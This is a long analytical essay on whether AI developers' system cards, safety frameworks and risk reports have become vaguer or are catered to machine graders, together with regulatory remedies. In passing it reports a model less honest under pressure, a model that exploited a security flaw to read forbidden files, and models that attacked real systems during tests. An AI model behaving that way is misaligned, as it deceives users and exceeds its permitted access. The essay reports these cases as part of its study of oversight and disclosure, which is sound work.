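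This would count as obfuscation in a company filing. Whether the headline was misleading is partly a matter of judgment, because a card has to summarise hundreds of results and some will always get less attention. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and describe the problem as industry-wide.

Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which occurs when a model trains on the questions that will later test it. This is withholding, although Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did. Another criticism was that a safeguard reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. By 11 June, two days after releasing the card, Anthropic had revised it to describe a safeguard that switches the user to an Opus model instead, so the criticism applies to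 the original version.

Outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, a lot of computing power or settings unavailable to the public. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in *Evaluation Cards*. They checked whether about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models came with the basic settings needed to repeat each test, such as the prompt's wording, the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are.

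Nearly all the results (96.5%) lacked at least one of these. Where a developer and an outside organisation both reported results, the outside organisations supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers 0.0%. Part of this gap may come from how the data reached the database. Outside testers often use open software that records settings automatically, while a developer might describe them in a paragraph that a program doesn't collect. The comparison covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show that developers used to disclose more.

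Missing settings matter because readers can rarely compare one result with another. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and test. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Reuel and colleagues cover tests of all kinds, many of which measure ability rather than safety.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

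In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because the company's threshold for AI-accelerated progress requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

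METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

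In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold.

If the true figure was 1.97, "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate, as is the pump maker's statement that sales "came in below" last year's. More importantly, the public version omitted Anthropic's own view that the figure might exceed two. Its readers couldn't know that a small error in the estimate would put Anthropic over the threshold.

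METR doesn't know the exact figure either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied the review. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but Brinsa reports that 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

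Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, noted on 6 November that Anthropic's share-offering filing at the time said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. She judged from METR's published findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it.

### More pages, redlines and outside reviews

Developers also disclose much that they once did not, including findings that a company wanting only to look good would have left out. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages and includes the British test that Simula cites against the company. In the later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that an outside tester saw it exploit a security flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

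Some developers now also correct their cards openly. A day after publishing its card for Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic listed several corrections, including the removal of a quotation that had come from a different model.

Anthropic is the only developer in Zhu's collection that publishes redlines of its framework. It did so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. A separate Anthropic document on legal compliance has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the changelog against them. Google DeepMind's most recent revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

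Outside review of risk reports has become more common. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

These reviews seem to have changed some of the reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February 2026 report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR (2026) published one review of the report as it stood and another that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make in response.

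But the reviewers depend on the company for access and need its permission for what they publish. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For the Mythos 5.1 card, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own evaluation, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. By November, METR had obtained the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something, even if it couldn't say what.

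Developers have also been less open about most of the products built on their models than about the models themselves. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes an index of 30 leading AI agents, only four of which had their own system card. The developers of 25 of the agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

### Why developers might have made these changes

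The finance researchers who studied negative words could compare a list that programs used with one they didn't, before and after the first list was published. Nobody has made a comparison like that for AI safety documents. The timing of the changes also gives little reason to think that automated graders caused them. In Zhu's data, 78% of changes to existing commitments before 2026 were weakenings, compared with 72% afterwards. The AI Transparency Atlas appeared in December 2025, too late to explain most of the earlier changes, though developers may already have known that people used language models to read their documents. Removing a specific number such as "2x" would also be unlikely to raise the score from a grader that rewards detail.

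Competition better explains the weaker promises, because developers have written it into their frameworks. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind can consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework commits the company to delay development when it has a significant lead, and Anthropic explained that it wanted promises it could realistically keep alone. Anthropic also gave competition as the reason for the redactions in METR's assessment. It is less clear why competition would make a developer's changelog vague, since rivals can compare two versions of a framework as easily as anyone else.

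Legal risk could explain some of that vagueness. Once a law requires a developer to follow its published framework, a precise promise becomes easier to enforce, and a plaintiff could use a changelog entry that says "we weakened this". Microsoft cited regulation as its reason for reviewing its framework less often. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and the strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had an effect, and many promises had become weaker before the law existed.

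Security concerns don't explain the silent revisions well. Under the strict definition, 55% of changes to security commitments were silent, compared with 78% of changes to commitments about governance, such as which committee reviews a decision. The margins of error overlap, but there is no sign that developers were especially quiet about security. Developers do have a good security reason to withhold some test results, since a full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might help someone repeat it.

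Many omissions may come from haste or from the way large organisations work. The corrections to the Fable 5 card included figures labelled with the wrong model's name and a result attributed to the wrong setting. Writers who make mistakes like these could also overlook a changed clause in a long policy. Zhu suggests that the people who write a changelog describe the themes they meant to change and don't notice every commitment that changed along with them. That would explain why a third of the changes were partially announced. Carelessness alone shouldn't make companies announce weakened commitments less openly than strengthened ones, but a wish to look good to journalists, customers or governments could, even if no program read the document.

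Tests can also stop being informative as models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

A developer has a legitimate reason to replace a numerical threshold with a judgment when its tests stop being informative. Anthropic used to require a full assessment when a model became four times more capable by a measure based on computing power, but it dropped that rule and now publishes risk reports every three to six months instead. xAI used to require its models to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, but it replaced that requirement with a general statement about acceptable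 risk. xAI published no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether the test had stopped being useful or the company wanted more leeway.

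## Whether the pattern in filings would carry over to safety reports

xAI's silence about its old limit leaves outsiders guessing at the company's motive. But they can still ask whether AI developers have as much to gain from writing for programs as listed companies do. Developers can learn the scoring rules more easily than companies can, and editing costs them less, but a score matters much less to them. How easily someone could catch them depends largely on whether the model is public. No study has measured any of this for safety reports, so the comparison is an inference from the research on filings.

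### What a developer would gain

A company writing a 10-K can look up Loughran and McDonald's word list, but hedge funds keep the rest of their formulas private. The people who score AI developers' documents publish far more. The AI Transparency Atlas has published its scoring weights, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index releases a report on each company. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, quotes the passages from Anthropic's public documents that the scorers used as evidence, so other developers can see what kind of answer the scorers look for.

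The stakes of machine reading are lower for safety reports, though. A program's reading of a filing can move a share price within seconds, whereas a poor place in a transparency ranking has done developers little harm so far. Human readers do them more harm. After Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had attacked real systems during security tests, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress used the company's own account against it in a follow-up letter, pointing out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A developer that expects letters like this has a reason to disclose less, even if no program ever reads its reports.

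Wording is easy to change in both kinds of document, but a safety report has no prescribed order and no auditor, and a single word can determine its conclusion. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rates "alignment risk", roughly the danger that a model causes catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. Until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June 2026, the card's summary listed this risk as "low", while a later section listed it as "very low". The error made the models look riskier, so it can't have been catering to machine readers, but a program that read only the summary would have recorded the wrong rating.

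A developer may still cater to machine readers when it has little at stake, if editing takes little enough effort. In the pump makers' model, a company that values each point at 1 (*w*) and has an editing effort of 0.1 (*c*) adds ten points. A developer that values each point a tenth as much, but can edit with a tenth of the effort, also adds ten. A language model that rewrites a section in seconds lowers *c* for everyone.

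Many claims in safety reports are also harder to check than a sales figure. Brinsa reports that in METR's main analysis, Anthropic's models had recently improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own index of capability. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A developer could choose a convenient figure from that range without writing anything false. METR worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself. Once a model is public, an outsider can at least test its safeguards and compare the results with the model's card.

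### Readers that the developers built

Some investor relations departments reportedly test their drafts on algorithms similar to the ones investors use. An AI developer could test a draft on the same model its customers will use to read it, or on the next version before anyone else has it. This would help less with the Atlas, where two of three language models have to produce the same label. If the three come from different companies, a developer's own model would produce only one of the three labels.

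A developer's model may favour its maker's text even if nobody tests a draft. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. The researchers measured

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model.

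If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, its self-preference is two places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, including some whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest. Differences in answer quality can't explain this, because every judge ranked the same texts. A scoring rubric did not remove the bias.

Self-preference may come from writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues asked ten models to judge sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, so that the judges saw no one's writing style, and self-preference disappeared. When the researchers added labels, the models scored sets labelled as their own higher and sets labelled as another model's lower, whether or not the labels were true. The effect of labels isn't settled,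 however, because naming the models behind the medical answers slightly weakened the bias that Ansari and colleagues had found.

If Claude helped write a system card for Anthropic and a customer then asked Claude to grade it, the writing style and Anthropic's name could both raise the grade. The customer could delete the name but not the style. The experiments used medical answers and sets of story requirements, so nobody knows how large the bias would be for a 300-page report.

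Published reports may also enter the training data of later models. According to the Stanford report, Anthropic runs a general-purpose crawler that collects public web pages, where safety reports, scoring rubrics and critics' reviews all appear. A model that has learned its developer's conclusions in training might repeat them when a user asks for an independent opinion. Developers can try to keep documents out of training, but this doesn't always work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes repeated failures of a mechanism for excluding data, and says that some of Anthropic's safety tests leaked into training data.

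### Reports that models write and review

*More Than Human* used language models to detect AI-generated language in earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. It found that managers with stronger motives to mislead investors used less of this language, even though AI can produce endless flattering drafts. The AI-generated language was more positive and more sophisticated than the rest. Calls with more of it had larger share-price reactions, narrower bid-ask spreads and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. These benefits were greater where the chief executive's own style was unclear, which suggests that AI helped some managers explain themselves.

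However, the detector can only find text that still looks AI-written. A manager who used AI to draft something misleading and then reworked every sentence would appear to have used AI less than they did. Most of the study period also predates ChatGPT. And executives on earnings calls have to answer analysts' questions and can face lawsuits from investors, while nobody publicly questions the writers of a system card on the day it appears. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that AI-drafted system cards would be honest.

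A draft can also become less informative without anyone wanting to mislead. Esade's *When AI writes risk* warns that AI may steer companies towards language that is fluent and comparable but "less sensitive to what's actually changed". A system card drafted from the previous one could have the same problem. If a new model is worse at resisting malicious instructions, readers could easily miss the change in a paragraph that reads almost exactly like last year's.

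Anthropic has used a model as a critic too. According to The Next Web, it gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of its August 2026 risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, called the assessment candid and largely faithful, but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report, without first fixing everything the model had raised.

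This review found that information had been withheld, which no program could have detected from the published text alone. But Anthropic built the reviewer, chose what to ask it and decided what to publish. Models favour their own side's work in experiments, so outsiders should probably trust the reviewer's criticism more than its praise.

### How each part of a report might change

If programs do more of the reading, layout will probably change first, because better headings take little work and help people too. Developers might put short answers near the top and adopt a rubric's headings, which would reduce the number of different section names from the 947 that the Atlas researchers found. This prediction and those for the other parts of a report are inferences, and some of the changes may happen for other reasons.

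Word choice could change in different ways depending on which program reads the report. A transparency grader rewards a full account of tests for deception, while a fund that counts negative words would probably give the same passage a lower score. A publicly traded developer might therefore write in detail in its system cards but cautiously in its filings. In the cards, developers catering to a grader would be more likely to echo its rubric than to avoid negative words. They might also write longer cards. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which some language-model judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the researchers had paired them with unrelated questions.

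Developers are more likely to choose favourable tests than to falsify results. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, point out that developers often test different things and, even on the same benchmark, may use different versions, tools or settings. For public models, programs that compare these results with outsiders' tests could make the published figures more accurate, as machine readers seem to have done for company accounts. Such programs can't do this for Anthropic's "Model 2", an internal model that the company doesn't plan to release. Even an accurate figure may prove little. METR judged a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, cited in the company's February risk report, to be weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

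Machine readers should affect thresholds least, because changing a threshold alters what the developer has to do, and governments, lawyers and staff read thresholds closely. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reports that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. This changes the policy's substance, so it goes well beyond catering to machine readers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects leading developers to change a threshold or find a way around it whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Programs might even discourage such changes by making it easy to compare every version of a policy.

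What developers leave out of their safety reports will probably depend on the checklist used to score them. A developer loses points for leaving out a listed item, so it should cover those items more fully. It earns no points for items the checklist's designers didn't think of, and may stop publishing them. Machine readers that fill gaps with guesses would make this worse. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* linked such guesses to companies issuing fewer forecasts after ChatGPT's release. If a new model's system card omits how often the model deceives users, a customer who asks a language model for that rate might get the old model's figure and never learn that the developer had stopped reporting it.

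### Forecasts for system cards

Some observers expect system cards to get worse. As models become more dangerous, a developer that wants to call the risk low will have to go further beyond what the evidence supports. Governments will also be more willing to intervene, so publishing an alarming card will be riskier for the developer. Developers will rely more on research they have to keep secret, and faster releases may lead them to test an earlier version of a model than the one they release.

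AI drafting could add to the problem for a while. The danger is greatest when drafts look good enough to publish but contain errors that tired staff miss, since nobody relies on a model that writes obviously bad reports and relying on a very good one does little harm. Current models may be at that middle stage. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

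Developers may also optimise for what they measure. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden faults, partly because its tests would probably have found them. But thezvi objects that a company that knows what it will measure will probably shape its models around those measures, even if it never trains directly on the tests. A system card could then report its results accurately and still make the model look better than it is.

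The same pressures could improve the cards. AI can repeat experiments and read far more transcripts than staff have time for. If the cards matter more, developers have a reason to spend more on them, and governments, rivals and outside researchers to check them more closely for mistakes.

Anthropic's August risk report gives this forecast some support. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. A review found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic still published the failure and retroactively raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". Thezvi had doubted the value of periodic risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much voluntarily.

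The form of the report may also matter. A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough, so a writer with weak evidence has a strong reason to defend that conclusion anyway. A risk report can still serve its purpose when its risk estimate goes up. Anthropic, for example, raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low because of uncertainty over recent incidents. But the step-by-step argument of a safety case makes gaps easier to find.

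Programs should help most with public models, because outsiders can check the reported results. The argument that reports will get worse is more convincing for internal models, because the developer controls nearly all the evidence. If developers keep more of their best models to themselves, the average system card could improve while outsiders learn less about the most capable models.

### A test built around a published rubric

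Researchers could look for catering in system cards much as Cao and colleagues did in filings, with a published rubric in place of the 2011 word list. The Atlas presented its scoring system in December 2025. It gives four points for deception and none for evaluation awareness, although both affect how far readers can trust a model's good behaviour. A researcher could collect cards from before and after that date, sort their topics into those the rubric rewards and those it ignores, and calculate

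effect = change in detail on rewarded topics − change in detail on ignored topics.

Suppose one developer's average card goes from 40 to 55 detailed sentences on rewarded topics, and from 30 to 37 on ignored ones. The increase of seven on ignored topics is an estimate of how much the rewarded topics would have grown without the rubric. Subtracting it from the increase of 15 on rewarded topics leaves eight sentences, which is the estimated effect of the rubric.

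Those eight sentences might contain useful information. People who don't know a card's date should therefore also count its distinct facts, such as which tests the developer ran, their sample sizes and their results. The researcher can then compare the reported results with independent tests of the same models.

| Detail on rewarded topics | Distinct facts | Match with independent tests | Likely explanation |
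|---|---|---|---|
| More | Unchanged | Unchanged | Catering |
| More | More | Unchanged or closer | Fuller disclosure |
| More | More | Further apart | Selective or misleading results |

A stricter test would compare phrases instead of topics. Researchers could write the same fact in several ways, run each version through the graders, and keep the pairs that people find equally informative but the graders score differently. If developers' cards moved towards the phrasing that the graders score higher, the change would be hard to explain as an effort to inform human readers.

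The Atlas's release date makes the results of either test hard to interpret. California's law on frontier AI took effect only a month later, in January 2026, and may have led developers to write more on some of the same topics. Cards may also change because each describes a new model, which may need new evaluations. The release of a future rubric would be better to study, especially if researchers published their predictions beforehand.

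### Too few developers

Only seven of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection had published more than one labelled version of their framework. Suppose three of the seven have strong reasons to care about their scores and four don't. Even if all three changed their wording more than each of the other four, chance alone would produce that result one time in 35, or 2.9%, because there are 35 ways to choose three developers from seven. If one of the three came behind just one of the four, the probability of a result at least that strong by chance would be 5.7%, above the usual 5% limit.

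An effect as small as the one in filings would also be hard to detect in system cards. Filings with machine readership one standard deviation higher had about 0.1 fewer negative words per hundred. Suppose system cards showed an effect of that size, but the count typically varied by 0.7 from one card to the next for unrelated reasons. Across twelve developers, the average change would have a standard error of 0.7/√12, or about 0.2, which is twice the effect. Reducing the error to half the effect would take about 196 developers.

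Studying more cards from each developer adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same writers and lawyers work on all of that developer's cards. Including smaller developers could make the sample larger. Zhu cites a study of 32,111 model cards, but most of the people who write such cards probably gain little from a high score.

Choosing at random which rubric items to publish would help more. The makers of a rubric similar to the Atlas, which has 36 rows in its table of weights, could score every item, publish half of them, and keep the other half secret for a year. Researchers would then compare items instead of developers, and there are more than nine billion ways to choose 18 items from 36. The comparison would show whether these developers respond to a rubric, but not whether others would, and it would fail if the secret items leaked.

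Researchers will also need dated copies of the documents. Zhu found that developers had changed the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label, without adding any new identifier. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including some the companies didn't announce.

The most direct evidence would come from the drafts. A reviewer with the kind of access Anthropic gave Mythos 5 could check whether staff ran a draft through a grader, what score it received and which sentences they then changed. Researchers who studied filings had no such records. One clear case would show that a developer had catered to a machine reader, but not how common the practice was.

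## What regulators can require, and how they can read the reports

A regulator is better placed than a researcher to obtain a developer's drafts, though neither California's law nor New York's requires developers to keep them. Regulators can also decide what a safety report must contain and how to read it. Nobody seems to have tested most of these measures on AI developers, so the case for them relies on research on company filings and on models of gaming.

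### The law in December 2026

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

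The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. Much of a typical system card, such as the results on conversations about self-harm, therefore falls outside the law.

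The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses much of the same wording. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the European Union, officials see more than the public does. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Developers may redact the report only where national security law requires it. For the public, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*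 says that signatories should publish high-level summaries when this is needed to reduce risks.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Enforcement began in August 2026 |
| After a material revision of the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The same | Write a changelog saying how and why; give the AI Office the update within five business days |
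| Misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk and on following the framework, unless made reasonably and in good faith | The same | The AI Act allows fines for misleading answers to official requests |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

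The EU figures in the last row come from Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. The firm also says the AI Office can demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk. For developers that signed the Code, the European Commission says it will focus on whether they follow it.

Congress could change the American rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026. California's law gives way to any federal law that preempts it, so its publication requirements could disappear unless Congress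 wrote similar ones.

### Fixed fields

A fixed field is a labelled space for one fact, in a format that every developer has to use. It makes bad news harder to hide and omissions easier to notice. Blankespoor found that companies put more figures in their footnotes once they had to label those figures for programs to read, and developers might respond in the same way.

California's law requires a report on a new model to include seven basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. But for assessments of catastrophic risk, it requires only summaries and sets no format. A regulator could require each test result to come with the version of the model, the wording of the prompts and the other settings that Reuel and colleagues found missing from nearly all published results. Each field could also allow the answer "not tested", so that a language model would find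 a clear statement where it might otherwise guess.

Developers already have most of this information, so the main work would be agreeing on definitions and keeping them up to date. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting suggested reviewing the Code at regular intervals, for example every two years. Reviews every two years would be slow for individual tests, which can stop being informative within a few model releases.

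The usual objection to templates is that they encourage box-ticking. METR (2025) has published a sample framework with headings that follow the Code, and a developer could fill in every heading with sentences that would be true of any company. The wording of the law can make this a little harder. California asks how a developer "approaches" ten topics, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Numbers are harder to pad than descriptions, but a developer could still focus on the tests that have a field in the template and neglect the rest.

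The Code requires a developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument that the risk is acceptable would no longer hold, which would be difficult to do with stock phrases. If the developer writes that the argument fails once outside testers can bypass a safeguard in under ten hours, anyone can later check whether testers have done so. A developer could choose conditions that are very unlikely to occur, so a regulator would need to reject conditions that could easily go unmet even if the model were dangerous.

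### A list of every changed commitment

California's justification and the EU's changelog both let a developer describe a revision in general terms, so it can explain at length why it made its safeguards "less prescriptive" without saying which ones. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list each material change and whether it makes the framework stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. For Microsoft's framework, one entry might state that improvements are now discussed every twelve months instead of every six, and label the change as weaker.

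A list of every change would have shown some that Anthropic's account of version 3.0 never identified. According to Zhu, the company dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, and the account didn't link them to that document. The account was already long, so listing every change would have added little work.

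A list may help more than a longer explanation. Across the eight revisions with an account, the strict silent revision rate had a rank correlation of −0.58 with the number of items in the account and −0.24 with its length in words.

A developer could comply with the duty and still hide a change. It could mark hundreds of trivial edits so that readers miss the important one, a risk Zhu acknowledges. It could also combine ten weakened commitments into one entry, or label a weakening as a clarification. A regulator could limit this by requiring the old and new wording side by side, with weakened commitments first. Programs can compare the two versions and find any edit missing from the list. People would still have to settle disputes about whether a change is material, a term that California's law doesn't define.

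The AI Office could begin without a new law, because the Code's signatories already send it every updated framework and the changelog. But if listing a weakened promise leads to lawsuits, developers may make vaguer promises from the start.

### Liability for misleading statements

The threat of lawsuits seems to limit catering in company filings and might do the same in safety reports. It is least useful against wording that is favourable but true, such as the pump maker's "came in below". It should have more effect on a safety report whose reassuring summary contradicts the results further down.

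The size of the fine matters too. If a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion has a 20% chance that a regulator catches and fines it for a misleading statement, its expected fine for one violation is at most $200,000 under California's law. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, so the expected fine would be up to $60 million. California's limit is low enough that a large developer might worry more about its reputation or a shareholder lawsuit. The law also forbids smaller frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties section covers only large developers.

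The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects developers who make honest mistakes in a field where tests are unreliable. It would also protect a developer that picked the most convenient of several defensible estimates. A regulator could respond by requiring developers to publish the whole range of estimates.

A company can avoid liability most easily by being vague, because it can't be wrong about a figure it never gives. Liability therefore works better alongside fixed fields, which require developers to state specific facts. But developers would have to pay legal costs even when they had done nothing wrong, and lawyers would probably remove some useful but uncertain statements from every report.

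### Releasing the evidence behind a claim

Readers can't check a statement that a model "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" without the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose that a leading machine-learning conference require this evidence. Researchers would list each safety claim in their paper along with the material needed to evaluate it. The strength of the claim would then depend on who could see that material:

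| Access to the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|
| Public, with enough detail to repeat the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Confidential, for a review panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| None outside the developer | Background only, with no conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold |

This proposal addresses selective reporting and partly answers the objection that detail can expose security secrets. A full set of prompts about biological weapons could help an attacker, but a cleared reviewer could examine it in private. If even private review is too dangerous, the developer can describe the test but can't use it to justify a release.

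Vishwarupe and colleagues expect some researchers to claim more secrecy than they need, so reviewers could challenge the choice. They also anticipate that researchers might avoid the rules by not claiming to have found a dangerous ability, so the rules would cover any paper that tests for one, whatever it found. The proposal is for research papers. A regulator that adapted it for system cards would need secure facilities and reviewers with the right expertise, and few people outside the developers have that expertise.

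California lets a developer redact information to protect trade secrets or security, but the developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as that is safe, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

For each relevant test, the Code requires the developer to give the AI Office at least five random samples of what the model received and produced, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples should help officials notice when a summary misdescribes a test, but five will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model deceives users in 2% of conversations, five samples have only a 10% chance of including an example. Raising that chance to 95% would take 149 samples.

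A dishonest developer could also keep drawing samples until it got one it liked. Even if the model deceived users in 30% of conversations, about one in six random samples of five conversations would show no deception. The regulator could prevent this by having the developer lock its records before the regulator chooses the samples.

Readers also need to know how an outside evaluation was arranged and carried out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "audit card" covering who the evaluators were, what they evaluated, their methods, the access and resources they had, how the integrity of the process was protected, and any review of the results. Readers could learn from it, for instance, that the developer paid the evaluators or could edit their report. The researchers found that most existing evaluation reports left out important information of this kind. An audit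 card takes little work to write, but it can be as selective as any other document unless the evaluators sign it themselves.

### A published rule that allows for gaming

A regulator that scores reports has to choose how much weight to give each feature. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by the economists Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, presents a way to choose these weights when everyone knows the scoring rule. The method is to measure how hard it is for people to change each feature, predict how they will respond to any set of weights, and choose the weights that give the most accurate results after they respond. Features that are easy to change tend to get less weight, especially if some people can change them more easily than others.

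They tested the method in Kenya with a smartphone app that imitated digital lenders, which use people's phone habits to decide who gets a loan. They first paid participants to change particular habits, to learn how hard each was to change. They then offered rewards that depended on how an algorithm classified each person. When participants knew the rule, the new method classified them more accurately than standard machine learning did.

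Applied to safety reports, the method might work like this. Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the quality of a developer's safety work from the tone of its report and from the results of outside tests. In old, ungamed reports, tone happens to be the more accurate of the two. With a weight of *a* on tone and *b* on the outside tests, the average squared error is

(1 − *a* − *b*)² + *a*²/2 + *b*² + 4*a*⁴,

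in units where the variance of quality is 1. The first term is the error from responding too little or too much to quality, and the next two come from noise in the two features. The last is the error from gaming, which affects only tone and disappears if developers don't know the rule.

| Rule | Weight on tone | Weight on outside tests | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights, unknown to developers | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
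| Standard weights, published | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Weights that allow for gaming, published | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Publishing the standard weights doubles the error, making it as large as if the regulator ignored tone and used only the outside tests. Publishing the new weights adds only 0.07 to the error. These numbers are invented, but they show how a regulator could publish its rule and still keep most of the score's accuracy.

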